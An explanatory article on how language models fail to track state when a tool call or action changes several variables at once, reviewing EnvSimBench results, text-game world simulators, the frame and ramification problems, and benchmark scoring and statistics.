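# State-tracking failures in language models when several variables must change together in one step

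## State, operations and simultaneous change

State tracking means working out the values of a set of variables after an operation has acted on them. Ordinary software stores the values and overwrites them. A language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text how to continue a text, instead predicts the new values from a description of the stored values and the operation. In *EnvSimBench*, Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on tool calls, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. They found that the models were almost always right when nothing changed and mostly wrong when several values had to change at once. It is less clear how far that pattern holds for other tasks and models, or what causes it.

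The practical interest comes from training agents, which are language models that act by calling tools such as a booking system, a database or a calendar. Agents need environments to practise in, and *Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?* (Wang, Todd and colleagues, 2024) notes that a simulation can take a team of experts weeks or months to build. It is cheaper to have a second language model stand in for the environment. When the agent calls a tool, the second model writes the tool's response, so nobody has to program a database. This works only if the second model correctly tracks the contents of the simulated database. If it drops a change, the agent goes on practising in an inconsistent environment, and the scores that guide its training reward the wrong behaviour.

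When a tool has working code, running it is better than having a model predict the result. Liu and colleagues got their correct answers by running the code, and they caution that environments with unwritten rules need separate tests. A model that simulates the environment would also save the most work in those cases.

### A library's return desk

The state is the full set of named variables and their values at one moment. For example, a library's software might store the status of every book, the number of books each member has out, and a log of events. One of its tools, `return_book`, takes a book and a member. Here is a small part of the state before and after someone calls `return_book` for book B7 and member M3.

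| Variable | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Status of book B7 | on loan | available |
| Loan count of member M3 | 3 | 2 |
| Log record 58 | does not exist | book B7, member M3, event "return", time 14:05 |
| Status of book B8 | on loan | on loan |
| Loan count of member M4 | 1 | 1 |

An operation is anything that acts on the state: a tool call, a line of a program, a move in a text game. The transition function T turns a state and an operation into the next state:

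next state = T(state, operation)

Wang and colleagues write this as the function T: S × A → S, where S is the set of possible states and A is the set of possible actions. The function returns a whole state, so its output includes the last two rows of the table as well as the first three.

The tool is named for the change in the first row. The lower loan count and the new log record are side effects, which are changes that an operation causes beyond the one it is named for. The time in the log record, 14:05, is a runtime value. It appears in neither the stored state nor the call, because the software reads it from a clock when the code runs. A model that sees only the state, the call and the code can predict that the field will hold a time, but not which time. It can work out the record number if the software takes the next number after 57, but not if the software builds the number from the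 clock. Liu and colleagues handle this by giving T a third input for runtime values, so that the next state is fully determined only for a given clock reading.

The tool also sends back a reply, such as "Book B7 returned". A model that simulates the tool has to produce both the reply and the next state, and it can get the reply right while failing to update the loan count.

State-preserving operations, such as looking up a title, leave every variable as it was. A rejected request can do the same. If a librarian calls `return_book` for B7 again at 14:06, the book is already available, so the software returns an error message. Wang and colleagues call such transitions "static" and the rest "dynamic". To tell which kind a call is, a model has to check it against the stored values and the tool's rules, because the tool's name is not enough. The same call changed the state at 14:05 and preserved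 it a minute later, and the second call would also have changed the state if the library logged refusals.

### Counting the changes

The change count, k, is the number of entries that differ between the state before an operation and the state after it. For the lookup and the refusal, k = 0. For the successful return, the natural count is k = 3, consisting of one status, one loan count and one log record.

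That answer counts the new log record as one change. The record has four fields, and counting each of them gives 1 + 1 + 4 = 6 for the same event. Liu and colleagues define k as whatever their comparison procedure records, and their worked examples suggest that a new record counts once however much it contains, while an edited record counts once per edited field. One of their tools, `return_equipment`, closely resembles the library's. It updates four fields and creates one log record, so k = 5. A call that adds three wildlife observations has k = 3, although each observation has several fields. A call that overwrites every field of an existing reservation counts once per field.

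The value of k also depends on how the database is designed. If the library worked out loan counts from a list of loans on request instead of storing them, and that list depended only on each book's status, the return would have k = 2, though the event at the desk would be no simpler. So k = 5 in one benchmark may not be comparable to k = 5 in another. k also doesn't measure how much thought each change takes. A library that closes for ten days might add ten near-identical entries to its calendar. That gives k = 10, but three unrelated changes could easily be harder because the ten entries follow a single pattern.

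### Several variables in one step

A simultaneous update is one operation that changes two or more variables, with each new value computed from the state before the operation. The neatest example is a line of code from the official Python tutorial:

`a, b = b, a+b`

In the statement `a, b = b, a + b`, Python evaluates everything to the right of the equals sign before it assigns the results. If a = 3 and b = 5, the right-hand side gives 5 and 3 + 5 = 8, so a becomes 5 and b becomes 8.

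Updating the variables one at a time gives the wrong result. Setting a to b gives a = 5, and setting b to a + b then gives 5 + 5 = 10, because a's old value of 3 has been overwritten. Updating b first also fails, because b becomes 8 and a then takes that value instead of b's old value of 5.

The tutorial uses the line to print Fibonacci numbers, in which each number is the sum of the two before it. Starting from a = 0 and b = 1 and printing b as long as it stays below 10, the program prints 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8. The version that updates a first and b second prints 1, 2, 4, 8, which is wrong, but no error message appears. In languages without parallel assignment, programmers usually save the old value of a under another name first. With a = 3 and b = 5, the steps are t = 3, then a = 5, then b = t + 5 = 8.

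The library return also meets the definition of a simultaneous update, but its changes can be written down in any order, because "available" depends on no other variable's new value and the new loan count depends only on the old one. Order would matter if the log also recorded how many books the member had out on arriving at the desk. The correct entry would be 3, but someone who lowered the count first and then copied it into the log would write 2. An operation can therefore be hard because there are many changes to find, or because the changes depend on the old values of other variables that are also changing. k measures only the number of changes. In long runs of swaps, where each swap acts on the result of the previous one, most of the difficulty comes from this dependence on old values.

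A tool's code usually runs line by line and may well pass through half-finished states during a call, but only the states before and after the call matter for the definition. For given runtime values, everything in the later state is a function of the earlier one.

A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and each token depends on the prompt and on what the model has already written. It therefore writes joint changes one after another. This resembles the faulty program, except that the old values are not overwritten. When the model writes that a is now 5, the prompt still contains the statement that a was 3. The model can still compute b correctly if it uses the old value of a instead of the new one.

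In reasoning mode, a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. These steps can serve the same purpose as t in the repaired program. The model can copy out the old values, go through the code line by line, and collect the changes before applying any of them. This doesn't guarantee a correct answer, since the model can also make a mistake in the intermediate steps and copy it into the answer.

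### One step or a whole history

In single-step prediction, the prompt contains the current state, and the model predicts the next one. In multi-step tracking, the prompt contains a starting state and a history of operations, and the model has to work out the current state. Suppose library member M3 starts with three books, borrows one more, returns two, looks up a title, and then tries to return a book that is already back on the shelf. M3 now has 3 + 1 − 2 = 2 books. The difficulty is in carrying the count through all of these simple operations and recognizing that the last two don't change it.

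Liu and colleagues describe the history-based case with a belief state, b(s) = Pr(S = s | h), which is the probability that the current state is s given the history h of calls and replies. If the model knows the full starting state, every rule and every runtime value, only one state is possible and the model just has to keep track of it. In a simulated environment that exists only as a conversation, the replies may reveal a fraction of what the database supposedly holds, in which case several states fit the same history.

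Both research teams excluded this second difficulty from their tests, so a model could not fail by forgetting earlier steps. Wang and colleagues always supplied the true previous state, and Liu and colleagues supplied the recorded state before each call, which prevented a wrong prediction on one item from affecting another.

A simulator in use has no such protection unless ordinary software stores the state, checks it and returns it to the model at every turn. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, reached at best 59.9% accuracy on whole transitions that changed the state. At that rate, the chance of getting ten steps in a row right is about 0.6% (0.599^10). This calculation assumes that every step changes the state, that errors are independent and that no later step repairs an earlier one. It illustrates how a simulator with a respectable single-step score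 can still be useless over many steps, but it is not a forecast, especially for newer models.

### What an action leaves alone, and what else it brings about

AI researchers divided this question in two long before language models existed. They wanted to describe in logic what actions do, so that a computer could derive the consequences.

The first half is the frame problem, which dates from 1969. It is the problem of stating the effects of an action without also listing everything the action leaves unchanged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* gives the example of a red object in a house. One rule says that painting an object gives it a new colour, and another says that moving it gives it a new position. If the object is painted blue and then moved to the garden, everybody would conclude that it is now blue and in the garden. But the two rules imply only that it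 is in the garden, because neither excludes the possibility that moving an object changes its colour. A rule could be added for every such non-effect, but M actions and N properties need almost M × N of them. A library with 20 tools and 500 stored properties would need nearly 10,000 rules, most of them as obvious as "returning a book does not change another member's loan count".

The solution is to assume that an action leaves a property unchanged unless there is evidence to the contrary. This default is known as the common sense law of inertia. Making it precise took years because classical logic cannot accommodate a rule with an open-ended list of exceptions, such as moving the object into a pot of paint. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy now calls the technical problem more or less solved.

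The difficulty of handling an action's indirect effects is called the ramification problem. *Ramification and Causality* (Thielscher, 1997) illustrates it with a circuit that has two switches and a lamp, where the lamp is on exactly when both switches are closed. At first, the first switch is open, the second is closed, and the lamp is off. Someone then closes the first switch. The direct effect changes only that switch, so both switches are now closed but the lamp is still off, which violates the rule. Either turning on the lamp or opening the second switch would satisfy the rule again, and the rule alone gives no reason to prefer one over the other because it doesn't specify causal direction. Thielscher's solution is to apply the law of inertia first, treat the result as provisional, and then apply causal statements one by one ("closing the first switch turns on the lamp, provided the second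 is closed") until the state is consistent. Writing every combination into the description of the action would also work in principle, but a switch that takes part in n such circuits would need 2 to the power n + 1 separate laws, or 2,048 for ten circuits.

The frame problem and the ramification problem depend on each other. *The Ramification Problem in the Event Calculus* treats the ramification problem as simply the frame problem for actions with indirect effects. This makes sense, because one can safely assume that the rest of the world has stayed the same only after finding everything that changed. If a robot takes a teacup out of a cupboard and a spoon is resting in the cup, the spoon has moved as well.

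Liu and colleagues put the tool's code in the prompt, so a model predicting the tool's results can read the line that writes the log record. Thielscher's indirect effects, by contrast, follow from general laws that the description of the action does not mention. The text games of Wang and colleagues are closer to this older problem. When a player turns on a sink, a cup standing in it also fills with water.

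The answer format also affects how much work the model must do for each half of the task. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 write either the complete next state or only the differences. To write a complete state, the model must copy every unchanged value, and it can make a mistake on any of them. Liu and colleagues ask for a list of additions, modifications and deletions, which a program then applies to the old state. The program leaves everything else unchanged, as the law of inertia requires. An empty list therefore gets every unchanged variable right, and for a lookup or a refused return it gets the whole state right. For the return of B7, however, an empty list wrongly leaves the book on loan, the member with three books out and the log one record short.

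## How EnvSimBench measured the gap in tool calls

EnvSimBench consists of 400 tool calls that Liu and colleagues recorded while real code was running. They therefore know the state before each call, the tool's reply and the state after it. The model under test receives the call, the state before it and the tool's code, and has to predict the reply and the state after it.

### From synthetic software to 400 test items

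Song, Chang and colleagues (2026) originally produced the code for *EnvScaler* because they wanted many environments for training agents. They had language models write 191 environments as code rather than simulate them call by call, because simulated environments tend to contradict themselves.

Each environment is a Python class whose data are the state and whose functions are the tools. The average environment has 18.58 tools, of which 10.44 only look something up and 8.14 can change the state. To filter out faulty code, Song and colleagues had one model make 100 test calls in each environment. Another model inspected the code, the reply and the change in state, and judged whether the tool had behaved correctly. They kept only environments in which at least 85% of the calls passed.

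One of the 191 is a mobile messaging application, for which Song and colleagues print both the code and an example of the stored data. In the example, conversation CONV001 between Alice Chan and Brandon Lee lists MSG002 as its latest message. MSG001 has the status "read" and MSG002 the status "unread". Working through the code by hand from that state gives these results for four possible calls, with the removal of a record counted as one change:

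| Call | Effect on the state | k |
|---|---|---|
| `mark_message_as_read`, MSG001 | none, since the message is already read (the tool still reports success) | 0 |
| `mark_message_as_read`, MSG002 | status changes from "unread" to "read" | 1 |
| `delete_message`, MSG002 | the message disappears, and CONV001 no longer refers to it | 2 |
| `send_message`, Alice to Brandon | a new message appears, and CONV001 refers to it instead of MSG002 | 2 |

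The deletion and the new message have the same k, but only the deletion is fully predictable. `send_message` writes a clock time and a random identifier, both generated at runtime, and the identifier also goes into the conversation. In their instructions for writing the automatic checks that score agents, Song and colleagues require only that a random or time-dependent field exist and have the right format. Liu and colleagues compare such fields exactly, so no model can achieve a perfect state match.

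To collect calls, Liu and colleagues ran GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, as the agent in all 191 environments for up to 30 steps each. At every step they stored the call (a), the reply (o), the state before the call (s) and the state after it (s′). They discarded the first step of each run because it had no recorded earlier state.

From this pool, Liu and colleagues chose 20 failed calls, 80 successful calls that changed nothing (40 with no argument and 40 with one), 50 calls with k = 1 or 2, 200 with k = 3 to 6, and 50 with k = 7 to 12. Within each group, they favored environments they had not yet used, and the 400 items covered 167 of the 191 environments.

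These proportions do not show how often agents make each kind of call. Three quarters of the items change the state, although most of the tools in the environments only look things up. Adding more lookups would raise every model's overall state match, and a baseline that always predicts no change already scores 25%. The scores for each value of k are therefore more informative than the overall average.

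### What counts as a match

Applying the model's list of changes to s gives the predicted next state. If a hat marks a prediction, each call receives two scores:

reply match = 1 if ô = o, otherwise 0

state match = 1 if ŝ′ = s′, otherwise 0

Liu and colleagues call these Feedback Match and Config Match, and report the average of each over a group of calls. A state match of 23% on 300 calls means the model got every entry right on 69 of them.

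Neither score gives partial credit. If a call changes five entries and the model gets four right, its state match is 0, the same as for an empty list. A single invented change also makes it 0. Replies are compared just as literally. Song and colleagues' tools wrap every reply in a structure that contains a success flag. On one failed call, the correct reply was `{'success': False, 'error': 'Security not found'}`, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 predicted only "Security not found". It scored 0 for the reply, although it predicted the state correctly.

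Python supplies the correct answers, so the scoring is reproducible and no human or model has to grade the predictions. But this also means that the code's mistakes count as correct. According to a comment in the messaging application's code, phone numbers must be valid before anyone can send a message. The function that checks numbers returns `success: True` even for an invalid number and records whether the number is valid in a separate field. `send_message` checks only `success`, so a message to the phone number "hello" goes through and receives the status "sent". A model that applied the written rule would predict an error and no change, and would score 0 on both measures. The pass mark for environments was 85%, so they probably contain other mistakes of this kind, but it is unclear how many affect the 400 items.

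EnvSimBench supplies the recorded state for each call, so an error in one call can't carry over to the next. In the messaging application, suppose a model fails to mark MSG002 as read, and the next call lists unread messages. If the model had to continue from its own prediction, it would include MSG002 and get the second answer wrong, even if it followed the code perfectly. With the recorded state, every error must arise within the call itself, for example because the model misreads the state, misapplies the code or leaves an entry off its list.

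### Seven models without reasoning mode

Liu and colleagues published their first results in May 2026. They queried seven models through the developers' public interfaces, with reasoning mode off and the same prompt for every model.

| Model | Developer | State match, k = 0 | State match, k ≥ 1 | Reply match, k ≥ 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | Alibaba | 100% | 23.0% | 64.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 100% | 22.7% | 75.7% |
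| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 100% | 22.7% | 72.7% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | MiniMax | 99% | 22.7% | 21.3% |
| GLM-5 | Zhipu AI | 100% | 21.3% | 81.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Anthropic | 99% | 17.3% | 12.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek | 100% | 10.0% | 68.7% |

On the 100 state-preserving calls, five models made no state errors and the other two made one each. On the 300 state-changing calls, the best model was wrong more than three times out of four. The top five models each got between 64 and 69 right, which is too close to rank them. Claude got 52 and DeepSeek 30.

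Claude and MiniMax scored low on replies largely because they left out the wrapper. The other five models matched the reply far more often than the state, so a correct reply often came with a wrong state.

### Accuracy by number of changes

The table below breaks the state-match results down by k and gives the lowest and highest score among the seven models. The original set has few samples at high k, which Liu and colleagues list among the benchmark's limitations. The published percentages imply 16 samples at k = 7 and between 4 and 11 at each higher value. In their October 2026 revision, they added an expanded set with 100 samples for every k from 0 to 12 (1,300 in total) and tested all seven models on it. The last column shows those results.

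| k | Samples in original set | State match, original set | State match, expanded set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 99–100% | 98–100% |
| 1 | 25 | 36–72% | 53–81% |
| 2 | 25 | 8–28% | 22–39% |
| 3 | 50 | 24–36% | 0–30% |
| 4 | 50 | 6–30% | 11–19% |
| 5 | 50 | 0–4% | 1–6% |
| 6 | 50 | 0–8% | 3–9% |
| 7 | 16 | 6–50% | 6–24% |
| 8 | 8 | 0–25% | 0–7% |
| 9 | 5 | 0–20% | 0–6% |
| 10 | 11 | 9–18% | 1–7% |
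| 11 | 6 | 0–17% | 0–8% |
| 12 | 4 | 0–25% | 0–10% |

Accuracy falls in broadly the same way on both sets as the number of changes (k) grows. With a single change (k = 1), even the best model got 19 of 100 calls wrong on the expanded set. By k = 5, hardly any predictions are completely right.

The decline is uneven. From k = 2 to k = 3, six of the seven models improved in the original set and one stayed the same, while all seven got worse in the expanded set. Both sets also show a partial recovery at k = 7, which Liu and colleagues attribute to calls that repeat one simple change many times. In the original set, MiniMax rose from 8% at k = 6 to 50% at k = 7, but the 50% represents only eight correct answers out of 16.

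### How certain the percentages are

At k = 12, the original set has four samples. Six models each got one right, scoring 25%, and at least five of them got the same one right. For one success in four, the Wilson formula, a standard way to calculate an interval around a proportion, gives a 95% interval of about 5% to 70%, so a score of 25% is compatible with a wide range of accuracies, though not with near-perfect accuracy.

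For the expanded set, Liu and colleagues give 95% intervals for two models at four values of k. They used the bootstrap, which treats the observed results as a stand-in for all possible samples. They repeatedly drew 100 results at random from the 100 observed, allowing repeats, and computed the score each time. Each interval spans the middle 95% of these scores.

| Model | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 5 | k = 12 |
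|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81% (72–88) | 39% (30–49) | 5% (1.8–10.2) | 8% (3.1–14.5) |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 53% (43–63) | 22% (14–31) | 1% (0–4) | 0% (0–0) |

For both models, the intervals at k = 1, k = 2 and k = 5 do not overlap, so chance in the choice of samples is unlikely to explain the decline. DeepSeek's interval at k = 12 runs from 0 to 0 only because all 100 of its predictions were wrong, so every random draw from them contains only wrong predictions. Liu and colleagues point out that this does not prove a success rate of zero. The Wilson formula gives an upper limit of 3.7%.

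Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found that the most common error bars, which assume that averages follow a bell curve, are usually far too narrow for benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred items. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, compared methods in simulations and warns against using the bootstrap for fewer than 100 items. The paper's software reports no statistics below 15 items, which would rule out every k from 8 to 12 in the original set. The expanded set has exactly 100 items per k, just enough that Arawjo's warning doesn't apply. When the score isn't close to zero, the choice of method makes little difference here. For 81 out of 100, the Wilson formula gives a range of 72% to 87%, almost the same as the bootstrap.

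Two results suggest that the expanded set differs from the original in more than size. At k = 3, DeepSeek predicted the state correctly on 12 of 50 calls in the original set but on none of 100 in the expanded set, although it matched the reply on all 100. If its true rate of correct state predictions were 24% in both sets, 100 failures out of 100 would be practically impossible. Claude's reply match on state-changing calls was 12% in the original set and between 50% and 80% at every k from 1 to 12 in the expanded set. Different tools, a different setting or a change in the model behind the interface could each produce such a jump.

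Liu and colleagues note that their intervals do not cover variation between independently generated datasets or between repeated runs of a model. They also do not report how many different tools the 100 calls at each k use. If many of the calls use the same few tools, the samples are not independent and the intervals understate the uncertainty.

Agreement between the models also needs careful interpretation, because all seven answered the same items and an unusually hard group of calls lowers all their scores at once. For example, all seven scored 7 to 17 percentage points higher at k = 2 in the expanded set than in the original, most likely because the original 25 calls were harder than the new 100.

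### What the authors claim

In the abstract of the first version, Liu and colleagues described a "universal state change cliff" and said that models "fail catastrophically" when several values must be updated at once. In the revised abstract they describe a "pronounced decline" instead, and in the revised conclusion they call the pattern "non-monotonic", meaning that accuracy does not fall at every step. The revised introduction keeps the stronger language, including "universal".

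The milder wording fits the expanded results better. Liu and colleagues add that using the same number of samples at each k does not separate the effect of the number of changes from the effects of the update pattern, the tool's logic and runtime values. A call with k = 5 usually differs from a call with k = 1 in several of these respects, so the table by k cannot show which of them makes the call hard.

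Their claim combines four statements, any of which could be true without the others:

1. Models predict the next state almost perfectly when a call changes nothing. Both sets bear this out for the seven models. The scores alone do not reveal whether a model recognized that nothing would change or is simply reluctant to list changes.

2. Models mostly fail when a call changes several variables. This holds for these tool calls under all-or-nothing scoring. It might not hold for other tasks, or under a score that gives credit for each correct change.

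3. Accuracy falls at a threshold and not gradually. Liu and colleagues describe a "qualitative" transition, but they place it inconsistently. In a heading they say that all models collapse from k = 3 onwards, while in the text below it the break comes between k = 4 and k = 5.

4. The failure is independent of a model's size and general reasoning ability. Liu and colleagues base this mainly on DeepSeek-V3.2, which does well on standard reasoning benchmarks but had the lowest state match of the seven. One such model is thin evidence for independence, since the other six could still follow the expected order.

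## What accuracy on unchanged state shows

The models in EnvSimBench predicted the next state almost perfectly on calls that changed nothing. A program that ignored its input and always returned an empty list of changes would also get all 100 of these calls right. It would get the other 300 calls wrong, for an overall accuracy of 25%.

Liu and colleagues report overall state matches between 32.5% and 42.3% for their seven models. The table shows the baseline alongside the lowest- and highest-scoring models.

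| Predictor | Right on 100 unchanged calls | Right on 300 changed calls | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "no change" | 100 | 0 | 25.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 100 | 30 | 32.5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 100 | 69 | 42.3% |

Qwen beat the baseline by 17 points, but 100 of its 169 correct answers were on calls that the baseline also gets right. The size of the margin depends on the share of calls that change nothing. If that share is u, the baseline scores u, and a model that is always right on those calls and right on a fraction c of the rest scores u + (1 − u) × c. With u = 0.9, the baseline would score 90%, DeepSeek 91% and Qwen 92.3%. All three scores would look excellent, and only 1.3 points would separate the two models, although Qwen is right more than twice as often on calls that change something.

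### What a perfect score can prove

A perfect score on unchanged calls proves that a model invented no changes. This matters for a simulator because an invented loan harms an agent practising in a simulated library at least as much as a missing one. Not all models score this well. Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model from Alibaba, got only 51% of the same 100 states right. After Liu and colleagues fine-tuned it (trained it further) on 5,000 examples, it got 99% right.

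It is harder to tell whether a model worked out that nothing would change. Liu and colleagues describe a call that the code rejected, but for which Claude Sonnet 4.6 predicted the reply "Workout scheduled successfully". Claude's predicted state was correct on all 20 rejected calls, so it must have listed no changes for this one either. A scheduled workout would presumably have added a record to the state, so Claude got the state right by leaving out a change that its own reply implied.

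Across all calls that leave the state unchanged, the seven models also scored lower on replies than on state, matching the exact reply 66% to 84% of the time. Some of the misses are formatting errors, such as Claude's missing wrapper. But when a call only looks something up, the reply is the whole result, so a model can return the wrong search results and still get full marks for state match.

Reluctance to list changes can't explain all of the results. A model that simply preferred an empty list would fail on calls with a single change, but the seven models got between 36% and 72% of those right. In a fine-tuning experiment, Liu and colleagues trained one version of the small Qwen model only on calls that change the state, so it saw no examples with an empty list. It still predicted the state correctly on 96% of the unchanged calls, though it matched none of the replies. The model probably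 recognized from the code that nothing would be written, rather than answering "no change" out of habit.

It is often easy to see from the code that a call leaves the state unchanged, because a function that only looks something up has no line that stores anything. Most of the 80 successful calls that left the state unchanged are probably lookups. Rejected calls are a better test because the model has to check the request against the stored values, but there are only 20 of them. By the Wilson formula, getting all 20 right is compatible with a true accuracy as low as 84%.

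A bias against making changes does seem to contribute to the failures when many changes are needed. Liu and colleagues report that many models returned an empty list for calls with five or more changes.

### GPT-4 and the text games

Wang and colleagues compared changed and unchanged cases before EnvSimBench, in a 2024 study of 31 text games, each about a scientific or common-sense idea such as mixing paint or heating a bath. They recorded 76,369 transitions and tested GPT-4 on 2,954 of them. For each action verb, they drew ten dynamic and ten static transitions, or as many as the games had. They gave GPT-4 the current state, the action and usually a description of the rules, written either by a human expert or by a language model working from the game's code.

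They also divided each transition into two stages, an action-driven change and an environment-driven change. In the sink and cup example, the sink turns on in the first stage and water fills the cup in the second. A transition can be dynamic in one stage and static in the other. If a player picks up an apple and nothing else happens, the action stage is dynamic and the environment stage is static.

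These are GPT-4's results with the human-written rules:

| Stage | Answer format | Static | Dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole transition | complete state | 63.5% | 59.9% |
| Whole transition | differences only | 73.9% | 51.6% |
| Action-driven | complete state | 77.5% | 77.1% |
| Action-driven | differences only | 90.2% | 68.4% |
| Environment-driven | complete state | 73.8% | 38.6% |
| Environment-driven | differences only | 92.3% | 22.2% |

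The 59.9% in the first row is the best result on whole dynamic transitions under any set of rules. A predictor that always left the state unchanged would score 100% in the static column and 0% in the dynamic one. GPT-4 scored below 100% on static transitions in every condition because it often invented changes or made copying mistakes.

The table also shows how much the answer format matters. When GPT-4 wrote out the complete state, it did only slightly better on static than on dynamic cases for whole transitions, and almost equally well on both for action-driven changes. The gap was large only for environment-driven changes, at 35.2 points. When GPT-4 listed only the differences, static accuracy rose and dynamic accuracy fell in all three stages. For whole transitions the gap grew from 3.6 to 22.3 points, although the model, games and rules were the same. In a static case, the model has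 many more chances to make a mistake when it must copy about ten objects than when it only has to return an empty list. Wang and colleagues suggest that listing differences makes the output more complicated when something has changed.

EnvSimBench also uses the list format, so the difference between its perfect and poor scores may come partly from how the models had to answer. Nobody has rerun it with complete states to check.

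GPT-4 predicted environment-driven changes less accurately than action-driven ones. Its best dynamic score was 49.7% on environment-driven changes, with model-written rules, and 77.1% on action-driven changes. When it had to predict both stages at once, it focused on the action's direct effect and more often left other properties at their old values, including some that it predicted correctly when it predicted only the environment stage.

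People found the games easier. Four of the paper's authors predicted transitions from the five games on which GPT-4 had done worst, and averaged 80% accuracy. GPT-4 scored 49% on the same transitions, but that figure means little by itself because the researchers had tried to choose equal numbers of its successes and failures. The human result shows that a person who has the rules can usually work out the answer.

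### A model that mostly learned to leave things alone

In *RLVR-World*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) used the same games to train a far smaller model, with 1.5 billion parameters. They first used supervised fine-tuning to teach it to imitate answers from the much larger DeepSeek-R1, then applied reinforcement learning. The model wrote several answers to each question, a program compared each one with the true next state, and training made the better answers more likely. In the simplest version, an answer earned 1 if it was entirely right and 0 otherwise. Another version used a reward tailored to the structure of the games.

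| Predictor | Unchanged | Changed | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model before fine-tuning | 12.0% | 0.1% | 7.1% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 38.9% | 24.2% | 32.9% |
| After reinforcement learning, 0-or-1 reward | 73.6% | 33.1% | 57.0% |
| After reinforcement learning, tailored reward | 83.7% | 33.8% | 63.2% |
| GPT-4 | 73.9% | 51.6% | 64.8% |
| Always "no change" (calculated) | 100% | 0% | about 59% |

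The last row is calculated from the others. GPT-4's overall score is the average of its two partial scores, weighted by the share u of unchanged items, so 64.76 = 73.90u + 51.60(1 − u) and u = 0.59. The row for supervised fine-tuning gives the same value. Leaving every item unchanged would therefore have scored about 59% overall, slightly more than the model with the 0-or-1 reward and less than six points below GPT-4.

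Compared with supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning with the 0-or-1 reward added 34.7 points on unchanged cases and 8.9 points on changed ones. Unchanged cases are also more numerous, so they account for about 20.5 points of the 24.1-point rise in the overall score. The tailored reward added a further 10.1 points on unchanged cases and 0.7 on changed ones. Wu and colleagues write that their small model rivals GPT-4's overall performance but acknowledge that it falls short on changed cases, which they attribute to its limited capacity. It trails GPT-4 by 18 points on those cases, while the overall scores are less than two points apart.

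The training method may have contributed to the imbalance. It compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the other answers to the same question. If every answer is wrong, all the rewards are 0, so no answer is above average and the model learns nothing from that question. Changed cases are harder, so they would produce more such questions.

The same team also trained the model to predict how a web page changes after an action such as a click, and scored only the items that changed. Reinforcement learning raised precision, the share of predicted changes that were correct, from 49.0% to 72.8%. It raised recall, the share of real changes that the model found, only from 56.1% to about 64.5%. On web pages too, the model improved more at avoiding false predictions than at finding real changes.

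### ScratchWorld and the falling apple

Scoring only the changes removes the reward for copying. *SCRATCHWORLD* (Lin, 2026) presents a benchmark built around such a score. It uses Scratch, a programming environment in which people make games and animations by stacking blocks of code. The state of a Scratch project includes what appears on the screen, such as each character's position and costume, as well as hidden information such as variables, lists and messages waiting for delivery.

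As in EnvSimBench, the correct answers come from running the program. Lin used one version of the Scratch virtual machine, which executes the blocks, and fixed the random seed and the timing of every key press and mouse click. Each item had to give the same result in a second, independent run. This produced 892 items, some from real projects and some from ten families of small synthetic programs, each built around one mechanism such as a collision or a hidden variable. One family consists of actions that change nothing.

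Lin explains the scoring with a game in which the player catches apples in a basket. The right arrow key moves the basket 40 steps. With the basket at x = 208 and the score at 7, the player presses the key once. The basket would land at 248, but the edge of the stage stops it at 240, where it touches an apple. The apple disappears, the score rises to 8, and the program broadcasts a message that makes a penguin change its costume. Of the 496 fields in the state, 6 change and 490 stay the same.

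The changed-field F1 is 2c / (p + g), where p is the number of changes the model predicted, g is the number of fields that really changed, and c is the number of correct predictions. In the main version, a prediction is correct only if both the field and the value are right. A looser version requires only the right field. Three possible answers to the basket question score as follows.

| Answer | Fields correct out of 496 | F1, field only | F1, field and value |
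|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the old state | 490 (98.8%) | 0% | 0% |
| "The basket moves to 248" | 490 (98.8%) | 2 × 1 / (1 + 6) = 28.6% | 0% |
| Run the program | 496 (100%) | 100% | 100% |

Counting correct fields puts the copy within 1.2 points of a perfect simulation. Changed-field F1 puts them at opposite ends of the scale.

Copying also had high field accuracy in the benchmark itself, getting 91.4% of all fields right on 93 synthetic items that each span several actions. On one-step items with at least one change, its changed-field F1 was 0%, because copying never predicts a change. The two figures come from different sets of items, which Lin lists as a limitation, so they do not compare the two metrics on the same predictions. The basket example does make that comparison, but only for one hypothetical item.

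### Guessing the rules and following them

Lin tested seven models from 2026: Claude Opus 5, Kimi-K3, GPT-5.6 Sol, Qwen3.7-Plus, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, DeepSeek-V4 Flash and DeepSeek-V4 Pro. They are newer than the models in EnvSimBench and ran at their highest reasoning setting where the developer offers one. In the main test, the models were given the current state and the action but not the program.

Under these conditions, Opus 5 had the highest changed-field F1 on the synthetic items, at 30.0%. Kimi-K3 scored 27.3%, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 14.0%, and the other four models scored 5% or less. A fixed rule of thumb about what each action does, applied without a language model, scored 10.3%.

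Something changes in only 17 of the synthetic one-step items. The published precision and recall imply that these items contain 33 changed fields in total. Opus 5 listed 27 changes and got 9 exactly right. In 3 others it chose the right field but the wrong value, and the remaining 15 fields had not changed. GPT-5.6 Sol listed 10 changes and got 3 right. The gap between their scores of 30% and 14% therefore reflects a difference of six correct fields, and a different set of 17 items could easily alter the ranking.

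The result was starker on real projects, where all seven models scored 0.0% on the 72 items with changes. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol occasionally chose a field that did change, but never gave its correct value.

The models did not have the program, so this result does not show that they are completely unable to follow one. In the basket game, nobody could tell from the stored values alone that a score of 10 switches the level or that a catch changes the penguin's costume. The test measures how well a model guesses hidden rules from the names and values it can see. Lin did not test people on it, so it is not known how many of the 72 items a careful person could have solved.

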